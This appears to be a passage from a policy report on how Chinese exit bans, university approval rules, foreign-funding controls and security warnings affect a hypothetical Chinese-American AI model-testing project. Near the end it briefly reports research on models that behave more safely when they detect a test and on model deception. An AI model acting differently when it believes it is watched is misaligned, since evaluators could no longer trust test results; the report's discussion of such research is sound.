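The authorities explained little beyond which power they used to stop the deal. The wording that AFP and CNA quote doesn't identify the technology that worried them or indicate whether anyone had exported it illegally. The public also doesn't know the legal ground for keeping the founders in China, or whether the restriction has ended. AI industry analyst Max Liu told AFP that, in Beijing's view, letting a Chinese-grown start-up hand talent and technology to an American giant would have "set a bad precedent". That motive is plausible, but Liu is an outside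 observer.

The Manus case suggests that moving a sensitive project to Singapore may not put it beyond Beijing's reach. It is an imperfect comparison for a university project, because Meta was buying a whole company, including its staff and future products, while a joint test leaves the Chinese laboratory and its staff in place.

### Order No. 841

The reported bar on the Manus founders came before Order No. 841, so the government evidently thought it already had the power to impose one. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets authorities stop citizens who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving. The order, which has 19 articles and took effect on 15 September 2026, is more specific. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with an English translation. Article 4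 sets out three grounds for an exit ban on a Chinese citizen:

| What the person did | Who can impose the ban | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangered national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after embassies or other bodies verify the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
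| Broke rules on export control, technology imports and exports, or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No term stated |

The technology ground for an exit ban requires that a person has broken a rule and that the violation could endanger industrial or technological security. Actual harm isn't necessary. The phrase "or similar matters" allows this ground to cover violations of other rules, perhaps including those on data exports. No court has to find a violation first, so the ministry that enforces the technology rules can also decide that someone has broken them and bar that person from leaving China.

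This ground for an exit ban is harsher than the others in one respect, because it has no fixed term. A person punished for using a forged passport can be banned for at most three years, but an engineer who exported a restricted technology can be banned with no set end date. She can still challenge the decision.

Article 6 requires the authority imposing an exit ban to tell the person in writing about the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to seek redress. The authority can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Someone could then learn of the ban only at the airport, where border officers pass on only what the authority tells them to. Not knowing the reasons would also make the ban hard to challenge. Cases about sensitive technology seem especially likely to fall under this exception, because officials can easily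 connect them to national security.

Article 3 of the order also requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons for a trip, and lets immigration officers ask for documents and electronic data to check them. A foreign host who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. An American nonprofit that described a two-week working visit as a conference could get its guest into trouble.

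Article 5 lets authorities refuse travel documents or entry to foreigners on China's sanctions lists. In August 2026 the commerce ministry added seven American entities, including an NGO, to one of these lists, which bars people in China from cooperating with them, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). A Chinese university should therefore check the lists before signing an agreement with a foreign partner.

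### Who needs to worry about an exit ban?

A week before the order took effect, the Cyberspace Administration said online that it was aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not at citizens with legitimate reasons to travel (Associated Press report in ETV Bharat, *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security*, 2026). Song and Guan similarly say that authorities can't stop someone from leaving solely because of her occupation or employer, and that the order strengthens procedure by requiring written notice.

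Scholars and human rights groups are more concerned about how officials will use the order. Human Rights Watch objects in *China: New Border Decree Curtails Right to Leave* (2026) that the order leaves important terms undefined and lets authorities withhold notice. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that national security is now such a broad idea that people could easily face bans without even the basic procedural protections in the order. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how China uses its "wide remit" only once there are cases.

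Song and Guan are right that the technology ground for exit bans requires a violation, so it doesn't cover an AI professor who has exported nothing. But the rules on technology exports are broad enough that a careful person could break one by accident, for example by failing to register an agreement. Officials would then have to decide, without a published standard, whether the mistake might endanger technological security. The older Article 12(5) requires no violation, so Han Kun's reading of the order doesn't rule out a ban under that article.

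The order may change behaviour even if it leads to few exit bans. GRICI's *Open Doors, Tighter Controls* (2026), by Chien-Fu Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan, argues that restrictions on people help the state control know-how that engineers carry in their heads, which document checks can miss. Chen expects universities to narrow their fieldwork and joint research as a precaution. His prediction is reasonable, but he gives no figures on universities, and his main example is a bank, Wells Fargo, which suspended staff travel to China in 2025 after the authorities stopped one of its managers from leaving.

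It is too early to test these predictions. A law firm's analysis in the National Law Review (September 2026) found no implementing rules or official guidance. The order calls for detailed measures on immigration agents but not on exit bans, and no rules explaining the technology ground seem to have appeared by December. No ban on that ground has been widely reported either, but this is only weak evidence of restraint, because the order had been in force for less than three months and authorities can keep their reasons secret.

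### The methods exchanged in the invented project

Most of what the Chinese laboratory would explain to the nonprofit, such as its prompts and scoring rules, is freely exportable technology. The university's research office should still compare the methods with the 2025 catalogue and the October draft, record its conclusion, and ask the local commerce department whether the cooperation agreement needs registration. The record would help the lecturer if anyone later accused her of breaking the rules.

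To avoid an argument about the exam-grading entry, the laboratory should use human graders for the Chinese answers or, if it uses its own grading program, share only the scores. If the partners want to know what the model can do without its safeguards, the nonprofit should retrain its own copy in California so that the laboratory does not have to send altered weights abroad. Sending them might already require registration, and later a licence, if the model is above the draft's thresholds.

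The biology questions need a separate check. The October draft includes technology related to dangerous microbes, so a question that revealed a virologist's unpublished laboratory technique might count as an export. The authors' notes on their published sources would again be useful evidence. To address the Export Control Law, the agreement should limit who can see the questions and answers and forbid using them for anything except safety testing.

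It would also help if the laboratory published a short paper on its general testing methods after the university's secrecy review and before the lecturer travels. The paper could include the prompting procedure and scoring rules but none of the dangerous questions or answers. She could then discuss it in California with much less risk. Her notes should list the unpublished topics that the university has cleared, and she should politely decline to discuss any other unpublished work, even in informal conversation.

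If the partners later decide to test the model's hacking skills, they should treat this as a new project and ask about a licence before discussing methods. For the biology project, an exit ban on the lecturer seems very unlikely. But a ban could last for years, and the university might not learn the reason, so she should be free to decline the trip. The agreement could let the two sides settle scoring disagreements by video call instead of in person. The same technology rules would apply to the call, but the project wouldn't depend on her crossing a border.

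## Approval for joint projects, meetings and travel

Even when no law prevents cooperation, a Chinese professor needs her university's permission for most formal dealings with foreigners, and some requests also go to a ministry. Several universities publish the required forms, responsible offices and deadlines, which give a fair idea of how long it takes to arrange a meeting or trip, but not of how often officials refuse one.

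### Signing an agreement

Peking University's research office posts an English text of the Overseas NGO Management Law on its website. It lists the law under "process management" in its pages on international research cooperation, so it evidently treats compliance as a normal step in running a foreign project. Because the police filing must include the Chinese partner's own approvals, a university has to approve a project before filing.

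Universities publish much less about how they approve the agreement itself. An outsider can't easily tell which offices must read a contract with an American nonprofit or how long they take. Tsinghua has its own detailed rules for filing temporary activities with overseas NGOs, so laboratories there at least have a procedure to follow. At other universities, the safest first step is to ask the research and international offices who is allowed to sign.

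A late agreement can also delay travel. In guidance from April 2026, Beijing Normal University asks staff going abroad for joint research to attach the relevant pages of the project document.

### Hosting a meeting

Chinese universities cannot approve their own international meetings. Under Education Ministry rules posted by a laboratory at the China University of Mining and Technology, the ministry approves ordinary meetings and the State Council approves major ones. A natural science meeting counts as major if it has 300 foreign participants or 800 participants in total. In social science, the thresholds are 100 and 400. A workshop on testing methods would probably count as natural science, and one on AI governance as social science.

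Some meetings, whatever their size, need a written opinion from the Foreign Ministry or another ministry. These include meetings on sensitive or ideological subjects, meetings that touch on Taiwan, and meetings whose organisers invite foreign journalists, embassy staff or Western legislators. A small technical workshop in Beijing would be much harder to get approved if an American nonprofit brought a member of Congress.

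The ministry's rules date from 2006, but Changzhou University still cited them as the basis for its own rules in January 2025. The rules list bilateral meetings and working meetings within international projects among those that need the ministry's approval. Universities apply the rules through different procedures. Tsinghua's approval form is undated but probably comes from the pandemic years, because organisers of hybrid meetings are asked for an epidemic-control plan. Peking University has an undated guide, and Southwest Jiaotong University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University publish shorter summaries.

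| University | Meetings covered | Notice for an ordinary meeting | Notice for a major meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | Two or more countries, in person or online | 3 months before the university announces it | 4 months before the announcement |
| Peking University | Three or more countries, though two-country meetings use the same system | 3 months before it starts | 5 months before it starts |
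| Southwest Jiaotong | In person, online or both | 4 months | 5 months |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Three or more countries | No deadline given | A year's notice, then an application 6 months ahead |

At Tsinghua and Peking universities, even a small meeting follows the longer approval timetable if its subject is sensitive. Neither university defines "sensitive", and an official could easily apply the word to a workshop on whether AI models help people make biological weapons.

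Peking University's departments submit their plans for the next year's meetings each September. In March, they can add ordinary meetings for the second half of the year. Natural-science meetings with fewer than 30 foreign participants and no sensitive subject can skip the annual plan, which would help most workshops on model testing. Their organisers still have to apply three months ahead, and nobody may send invitations before the ministry approves.

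At Tsinghua, the organiser submits an application listing the participants, agenda and funding sources. It goes through a foreign-affairs officer in the department, the department's head of foreign affairs and its head of secrecy. The international office then reviews it, sometimes asks the research or publicity office to sign as well, and sends it to the ministry. Each reviewer inside the university can return or reject the application.

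The form also asks how any overseas organisation involved refers to Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. This is likely to come up if a nonprofit's website lists Taiwan as a country. If an overseas NGO attends or sponsors the meeting, the department must also complete the police filing and send proof to the international office two to three weeks beforehand, so it would have to file well before the legal deadline of 15 days.

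Foreign participants should assume that the ministry will learn what they present. Within two months of a meeting, a Peking University organiser has to submit a review of at least 3,000 characters. It covers the latest results of well-known participants, Chinese and foreign, and how far China lags behind the international level in the field. If the review is late, the university can't apply to hold any more meetings. The reporting requirement matters little for published work, but it is a good reason not to discuss unpublished tests at a formal workshop.

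### Online meetings and foreign visitors

The rules on online meetings apply to the university that hosts them. They don't mention academics who join meetings run from abroad, so a Chinese lecturer who joins a foreign nonprofit's video call appears to need no approval under them. If her laboratory hosted the call, it could count as a "working meeting" under a literal reading, and the ministry would have to approve it. The ministry probably doesn't want to review weekly calls, and Tsinghua's form, which has fields for meeting chairs and an opening ceremony, is clearly meant for larger events.

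Some institutions have their own limits on contact with foreigners. Jia Qingguo, a professor of international relations at Peking University, wrote in a proposal to China's top political advisory body that some institutes required two people's approval for a meeting with foreigners and a detailed report afterwards, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'*. He also wrote that experts couldn't meet the same foreigners more than twice a year. That limit would make a joint testing project unworkable, because partners need to talk every few weeks. Jia accepted that some limits were necessary but thought these had become unreasonable. He was concerned with advice to the government, not laboratory science.

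Procedures for inviting a single foreign visitor are harder to find than procedures for meetings, but the secrecy pledge attached to Tsinghua's form gives some idea of a host's duties. Under the pledge, laboratory visitors may not have contact with secret areas, secret projects, or "secret and non-official" materials. Read strictly, "non-official" could cover a spreadsheet of raw outputs on a laboratory's computer, so the host should have written permission for anything she intends to show. Tsinghua also asks meeting organisers whether they have checked the backgrounds of foreign experts.

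The US-China Education Trust's *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026) describes academic travel as still possible but different in important ways from earlier eras. The Trust took guidance from the State Department and the FBI, so American visitors may arrive with security advice of their own.

### Going abroad on university business

Universities define work travel broadly. Peking University Health Science Center's 2020 rules cover any trip abroad for a conference, a visit, teaching or joint research, whether the state, the university, the traveller or the host pays. A conference trip paid for by an American nonprofit therefore still counts as work travel. The rules forbid staff to work abroad without approval. Before approving a trip, the traveller's school reviews her political reliability, professional ability, access to secrets, schedule and source of funding.

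At Beijing Normal University, the international office handles trips of less than 30 days, and the personnel office handles longer ones. Staff normally apply three months before a trip, and no later than two months before. Each department reports its travel plans at the start of the year. Once the traveller has an invitation, her department posts the details of the trip for five working days so that colleagues can object. Online approval then takes seven to ten working days.

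The invitation must be on headed paper from an organisation in the traveller's field. It must state the purpose, activities, dates and who pays, and someone of suitable rank must sign it. Staff may not get an invitation through an agency or accept one from a foreign organisation's office in China, so an American nonprofit with a representative office in Beijing should send the letter from its headquarters.

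Permanent staff travel on a separate passport for official business, which the Foreign Ministry issues for an approved trip. Postdoctoral researchers and staff outside the permanent payroll also need approval, but they use their own passports. Nobody may change the activities, route or length of an approved trip without permission, so a lecturer invited to another laboratory while in California would normally have to decline.

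Who gives final approval for a trip depends on who runs the university. The Education Ministry at first let only 26 of its 75 universities approve their own staff's trips, but later gave the other 49 the same power, according to Kevin Prest of the British Council. Universities run by cities have less freedom. In 2024, the Capital University of Economics and Business still sent applications to Beijing's foreign affairs office for the city government's approval. This adds a review by officials who know less about the research than the university does and have less reason to support it.

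The university's Party organisation also takes part. In December 2019, the School of International Studies at Peking University required both its administrative head and its Party head to sign applications. An application then spent five to ten working days in the international office and another five to ten in the university's central office.

### Easier terms since 2016

In 2016, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council circulated guidance that made work trips easier for researchers. Beijing Forestry University recorded the guidance when it adopted the new terms that December. According to the British Council, the education or science ministry had often taken a long time to approve such trips, and the changes were meant for academics, not officials or administrators.

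Under the guidance, the number of academic trips, group size and days abroad depend on what the work needs, while administrative trips still have fixed limits. When the China University of Petroleum adopted the guidance in 2017, it listed teaching, training, research, academic visits, important conferences and duties in international academic organisations as academic. A visit to settle scoring disagreements is clearly research.

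Beijing Normal University counts negotiations over cooperation as administrative work, and the stricter rules apply to any trip that mixes administrative and academic work. A lecturer who adds talks about a new contract to an academic trip would therefore lose the easier terms. Professors who also hold management posts may not get those terms either. Beijing Normal applies the limits to teaching staff who hold posts of deputy division chief or above, whereas the China University of Petroleum seems to count academics in leading posts as researchers, which would make it easier for a dean to attend several safety meetings a year.

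The 2016 guidance still seems to apply. Beijing Normal University cited it in April 2026, and Nankai University's 2024 rules kept the distinction between academic and administrative trips.

Other public employees have faced tighter rules. A 2025 New York Times article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *No passports, no study abroad*, reported a ban on business trips abroad for "ordinary research, exchange and study". The ban is unlikely to cover university science, since Beijing Normal was still inviting applications for research trips in 2026. It probably applies to the general study tours and courtesy visits that universities class as administrative, although nervous administrators might apply it to research trips too.

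### Who keeps the passport

Universities take back official passports after each trip. Peking University Health Science Center (2026) gives staff 15 days after their return to hand in the passport and post the route they actually took, and one month to submit a report that covers how they followed the Party's rules against extravagance. At Beijing Normal University, staff can't apply for an official passport until their trip is approved.

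Employers sometimes hold personal passports as well. In 2019, the School of International Studies told staff of deputy division rank or above, and staff in the university's central offices, to hand in their official or personal passports to the international office after a trip. Other staff left only their official passports with the school. Newspaper reports suggest that the practice has since spread among public employees. Newser's *China Restricts Overseas Trips for Government Employees* (2025), summarising the New York Times, describes teachers and doctors who need permission to go abroad, some of whom must surrender their passports. Some cities make retired employees wait years to get theirs back.

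A scientist can't easily avoid these requirements by working abroad while on holiday. The Health Science Center's 2020 rules also require the university's approval for family visits and tourism. If she gave tourism as her reason and then spent two weeks in a laboratory, she would break her employer's rules and might also break the duty in Order No. 841 to give a true reason for travelling.

### Reported limits on AI specialists

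AI specialists face further restrictions that no university publishes. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to a Reuters summary of the report, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), executives in AI and other sensitive industries were told to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell the authorities what they did and whom they met.

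The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, but there was no official ban, according to Nover (2025). The officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the United States would detain one of them as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at America's request. The year before, the founder of a major AI start-up, whom the Journal didn't name, had cancelled an American trip on instructions from Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris, but the summary doesn't indicate whether anyone told him to.

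By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times published as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Some engineers had long had to report their travel plans, but hadn't necessarily needed permission. Government agencies reportedly chose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, not only their rank or employer.

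Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that the rule now also required the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get Beijing's approval, even for short trips. Officials had notified several people and planned to add more over time. It was unclear whether the families of everyone on the list were affected. The Business Times carried Bloomberg's text as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), and the date comes from a South Korean article, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026).

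All of this comes from unnamed sources. The industry ministry didn't respond to Bloomberg on either occasion, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded in May. The trend is more believable because two news organisations describe it, but the South Korean article repeats Bloomberg's account without independently confirming it. It is unknown how large the list is, what the criteria for inclusion are, how to get off it, or what share of requests officials refuse.

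None of these reports mentions anyone who works on AI safety. A safety researcher at a leading company could well be on the list, since those who test a model may know it best. Bloomberg notes that Beijing has also for years restricted the travel of prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, and that their families face similar limits.

### An employer's refusal and an exit ban

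Song and Guan explain that employers' approval of trips and custody of passports have a different legal basis from exit bans, so a university's refusal to approve a trip doesn't itself ban a scientist from leaving China. Travelling without approval is generally an internal matter that can lead to discipline. Border officers enforce a restriction only after an authority with the legal power to impose it has made a formal decision and notified them. Such an authority can impose a ban even if the employer has approved the trip.

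At Beijing Normal University, the system emails applicants when their requests are returned, and they can read the reason, correct the application and resubmit it. A person under an exit ban, by contrast, may never learn the reason for it.

The approval list for AI specialists doesn't fit well into either category. The government agencies that reportedly run it don't employ the staff of private companies, and none of the reports names a law behind it. Several published rules might seem relevant, but each has a problem:

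- The travel approval in the state secrets law could cover an engineer on a classified project, but not one who merely builds a very good chatbot.
- Order No. 841 can't explain restrictions that began months before it took effect, or that apply to people who have broken no rule.
- Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law is broad enough for almost any specialist, but it provides for stopping a person from leaving, and doesn't describe a standing duty to ask permission.

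The case for restricting families is even weaker. A spouse who has never seen the company's code has broken no technology rule, and it is hard to see how her holiday could endanger national security, unless officials fear that the family is about to emigrate. Song and Guan point out that Order No. 841's limits on acquiring foreign residence or nationality don't automatically apply to relatives.

The list therefore probably depends on unpublished instructions and on people's reluctance to defy them. A founder who needs licences, government customers and permission to release products has strong reasons to comply without asking for the legal basis. If someone ignored the instruction and went to the airport, the authorities would need a formal decision to stop her lawfully, and Article 12(5) would probably be the easiest legal basis to use.

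### The lecturer's trip to California

The lecturer in the invented project should allow more than three months to arrange the trip. The dates below are based on Beijing Normal University's processing times and the Health Science Center's deadlines for her return, with the project starting on 1 March and her flight on 9 November.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The department includes the trip in its plan for the year |
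| End of July | The nonprofit's signed invitation arrives, and the department posts the trip for five working days |
| August | The university approves the trip, which takes seven to ten working days |
| Late August | The Foreign Ministry issues her official passport, about seven working days after she gives her fingerprints |
| September to early November | She waits for an American visa, for which the university advises allowing eight to ten weeks |
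| 9 November | She leaves for two weeks |
| Early December | She returns her passport and posts her actual route |
| Late December | She submits her report |

The visa takes most of this time, because she needs an interview and can't control when she gets one. The partners therefore have to arrange the visit before they know whether they will disagree about the scores. If the first serious disagreement came up in October, she couldn't get to California until about January. The full-year police filing would still cover the project then, but she would need a new approval for the new dates.

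The invitation should describe the visit as joint research on scoring AI tests and include a day-by-day schedule, which is required for any trip of seven days or more. If the foundation's grant pays for the travel through the university's account, she should ask the finance office how to enter it on the form, which lists the university, the host and "other" as funding sources.

Her university is more likely than the border police to stop her. She works for a public university and doesn't build leading models, so she seems unlikely to be on the specialists' list. But a cautious dean who has heard the advice about America might ask whether the trip is absolutely necessary, and she would find it hard to say yes because the two sides could settle most scoring questions by video.

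Meeting in Singapore would spare her the American visa application, and Singapore generally admits Chinese visitors for short stays without a visa. She would still need her university's approval and the exit certificate that the Education Ministry issues to people travelling on official passports to visa-free countries. Beijing Normal University tells staff to apply for the certificate at least a week ahead, because border officers won't let them leave without it. The invitation is a larger problem. Peking University's School of International Studies wanted it to come from the place the traveller was visiting, so the partners might need a Singaporean university as host. Meeting in London or Paris would help less, because the 2025 advice also covered America's allies.

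The Americans could go to Beijing instead, but Tsinghua counts even a small two-country workshop as an international meeting. The laboratory would have to apply at least three months before announcing it, or four if officials considered the subject sensitive. A visit by one or two people to work alongside the lecturer might not count as a meeting, but the laboratory should ask the international office before inviting anyone. The visit should also appear in the project's police filing, because it would take place in mainland China.

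A video call is the easiest to arrange. The nonprofit should host it so that the university's hosting rules don't apply. The lecturer should ask her department whether it wants notice beforehand or a report afterwards, and get a written answer before the project starts, because a department that allowed only two meetings a year with the same foreigners would also rule out the calls.

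## Foreign funding and political suspicion

A joint project can comply with every published rule, including the ban on money from unregistered overseas NGOs, and still fail because a dean or a police officer distrusts its funder. Whether a legal grant attracts suspicion can depend on the subject of the work. According to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Chinese groups that deliver social services face fewer restrictions, while the authorities watch groups in advocacy, legal aid, labour rights or religion more closely.

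AI safety work could count as technical research, such as measuring whether a model can explain how to grow a virus, or as advocacy, such as campaigning for limits on models that can.

### The argument for controlling foreign money

Zhu Jidong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, gives the official reasoning in Beijing Review's *An Interpretation of China's Overseas NGO Management Law*. He writes that overseas NGOs have brought China capital, technology and management skills, but that before the law some never registered, some mismanaged their funds, and some took up political activities unrelated to their main work. He says some also worked with opponents of the Communist Party to promote a "color revolution", a popular uprising like those that brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine. By this reasoning, officials can't judge a foreign group only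 by the project it describes.

Zhu also argues that other countries do the same. Since 2012, Russia has required overseas NGOs that engage in politics to register under a special label. India put the Ford Foundation on a security watch list, began requiring government approval for its donations to local groups, and froze the bank account of Greenpeace's Indian branch. Zhu says China won't restrain NGOs whose activities are "legal and conducive to China's development". The second condition gives officials wide discretion, because they decide what is conducive.

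His evidence that foreign NGOs engage in political activity is weak because he names no group and relies on unspecified Hong Kong media reports that "hundreds" do. Russia and India are also poor examples for anyone worried that governments use such laws against their critics.

Examples from democracies support his argument better. On 30 September 2026, Britain's security service, MI5, warned that a Chinese institute was paying for academic research, some of it on AI, to improve the spying methods of China's Ministry of State Security. The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* reports that more than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to the institute's projects, many in good faith, and that those who continued would risk prosecution. ODNI's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a bulletin from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, describes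 how a professor at a US university shared genetic data with Chinese researchers and China's police ministry later used it to profile Uyghurs.

Zhu is right that governments of many kinds worry about foreign involvement in research. But MI5 named the funder, the China General Technology Research Institute, so academics know which relationship to end. The Chinese warnings described below don't name the foreign groups they accuse, so scientists have to wonder about every foreign group.

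### What the policy costs

Critics say the controls deprive useful work of funding. *Hope Is With the People*, a 2024 essay from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, reports that registering an office usually takes six to twelve months instead of the official 60 days. Give2Asia, an American group that passes on international donations, has a registered office but still waits three or four months for full approval of each grant.

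The essay also shows that in 2012, leaving aside groups that worked in several fields, the environment was the most common field for foreign NGOs, followed by health and education. By 2022 trade and international relations led, and the environment had dropped to seventh. This is good evidence that the police favour some kinds of work.

Its evidence of an overall decline is weaker. It compares the 758 offices registered since 2017, of which 86 had closed, with an earlier estimate of 1,000 to 6,000 foreign NGOs. Zhu uses the same estimate but explains that the 6,000 figure includes short-term projects. A fairer comparison is between the roughly 1,000 long-term groups before the law and the roughly 670 offices open in 2024, which shows a much smaller fall.

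Like Morgan Lewis, the German Marshall Fund finds that supervisory units fear the responsibility. It adds that local officials hesitate to support grant proposals because they fear reprisals, and it thinks clearer guidance from Beijing would help. That is plausible, but guidance wouldn't reward officials for supporting a proposal.

There is more evidence of fear than of outright refusals, as ChinaFile also suggested in its account of the police filings. The Fund reports that the police have unlawfully confiscated foreign grants to Chinese NGOs, but gives no names, dates or sums. It also cites an environmental worker in Guangzhou who expected her group to lose 10% of its funding in 2017 because some donors could no longer give.

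There seems to be no public case of an AI safety grant being refused or confiscated. This is only mildly reassuring, because so few Chinese groups work in the field that one or two quiet refusals could discourage the rest, and outsiders might never hear of them.

### Warnings from the Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, posts regular warnings about foreign spies on the messaging app WeChat, and newspapers repeat them. Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, counted 269 posts in 2025 by early November.

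Dang's *China's spy ministry raises alert over foreign NGO theft of 'environmental data'* describes a warning about foreign NGOs and foundations, in which the ministry accused two organisations of stealing data on nature reserves. In one case, a foreign professor confessed to collecting data "under the cover of academic cooperation", and the authorities imposed an unspecified punishment. In the other, a foreign university worked with the managers of a reserve in southwest China, with support from a foreign NGO. Many lawful research projects have the same combination of partners.

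Other warnings describe further ways in which spies are said to buy or collect information:

- In 2024 the ministry said foreign spy agencies had used consulting "as a cover" to obtain state and commercial secrets, according to Cai, in *China’s spy agency warns foreign groups are using consulting ‘as a cover’*. The authorities had raided several international consultancies the year before.
- On 20 March 2025 it warned about "disguised surveys, academic exchanges, and hobby groups", in the words of Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies conduct intelligence collection under guise of surveys* (2025). Its examples of sensitive subjects were weather, earthquake and marine data.
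- On 27 August 2025 it told two contrasting stories, which Purbrick summarises. A researcher called Zhang accepted paid consulting work from a foreigner he met at a university abroad, sold him classified data and ended up under arrest. A volunteer called Liu grew suspicious when a biology magazine asked for more details about an area he had photographed, and earned a reward for reporting it.
- In January 2026 it said overseas groups had lured Chinese institutions with funding or equipment into handing over biological samples and genetic data, according to Anews' *China warns of foreign misuse of research ties to obtain biological samples* (2026). It added that someone might use the samples to develop biological weapons, but also acknowledged that international cooperation helps biotechnology.
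- On 7 June 2026 it warned about paid research assignments that involved photographing equipment at military and technology exhibitions. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026) reports its argument that scattered public information can reveal secrets once someone collects and analyses it.

The ministry's June 2026 argument is a problem for model testers, whose best defence is often that anyone could ask a public model the same questions. An official who accepts the argument could reply that a careful collection of public answers is more dangerous than any single answer.

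The ministry has also mentioned AI, though not AI safety funders. On 5 August 2025 it warned that false or biased training data threatened AI safety (Zou 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so "AI safety" can also mean AI security. On 17 May 2026 the ministry listed AI, rare earths and semiconductors among the industries that foreign spies target, according to Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI*.

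A June 2026 notice matters more to testers in practice. It warned that relay services, which give people in China access to foreign AI models such as Claude and GPT, could leak data or send it abroad without authorisation (The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026)). Neither model is officially available in mainland China, so a laboratory that wanted to compare a Chinese model with one of them might be tempted to use a relay.

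Outsiders can't check most of the ministry's stories because it leaves out the names needed to verify them. Some of the danger is real. Purbrick notes that in May 2025 the CIA published two recruitment videos aimed at Chinese nationals. Still, he thinks the posts are also meant to instil suspicion of foreigners, especially Westerners. Lingua Sinica describes a 2026 review in which China Digital Times, which tracks Chinese censorship, examined three years of the ministry's posts. It found that the ministry had stretched "external hostile forces" to cover the most routine parts of daily life. A dean who reads these posts every week would understandably hesitate over a foreign grant, even if none of them mentions her field.

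### Do Chinese scientists see AI safety as a foreign agenda?

The accusation that AI safety is a way to hold China back became prominent in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging leading laboratories to slow down. A Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

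Amodei's critics could point out that he also urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and crack down on alleged distillation by Chinese laboratories (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while seeking to widen America's lead. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) at a Shenzhen institute, said talk of a Chinese threat served American geopolitics and raised the value of American AI companies (both remarks are from Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*).

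Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported that other experts went further. In their view, Americans aim to contain China whether or not they want to slow AI development. This claim is hard to test because, if it were true, no American position on its speed could count as sincere.

These quotations show that the suspicion exists, but not how common it is among scientists. Liu is the only named critic here who directs AI research, and a state newspaper chose whom to quote. The critics were also attacking a proposal by American companies to slow down, which is very different from testing whether a model helps people grow viruses.

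The same newspapers accept that some of the risks are real. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accuses American executives of protecting their market position, yet says "legitimate safety concerns around AI require global discussion". The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily described the slowdown plan as an attempt to blunt China's advance but also called for cooperation on dangers that neither country can manage alone.

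China's leaders have also treated AI risk as their own concern. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports a shift in Xi's speech to scientists on 8 July, from warning that AI might go wrong to suggesting that it already is. In an essay translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, calls for a system to prevent and control AI security risks. But he also describes AI as a new arena for rivalry between major powers, so his officials could cite the essay for or against a joint safety test.

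Some Chinese academics argue openly for working with Americans. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) urges the two countries to develop and govern AI together. Xiao Qian's opening essay in the Chinese edition describes AI safety as a subject for cooperation the two countries shouldn't overlook.

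Some Chinese scientists study problems that are also central worries of Western safety researchers, which makes it hard to argue that only foreigners care about them. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, describes a 2025 paper led by Yang Min of Fudan University on models that behave more safely when they detect a test. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worked on a method for reducing deception by models.

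Official support for this kind of research was less clear in 2025. According to the newsletter, an early technical document for China's standard on generative AI mentioned deception, self-replication and biological weapons, but the published draft and final version left them out. The final standard focuses on risks from models already in use. A foreign grant for research on more extreme dangers would therefore have looked unusual, and perhaps still would.

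### What Chinese writers leave out

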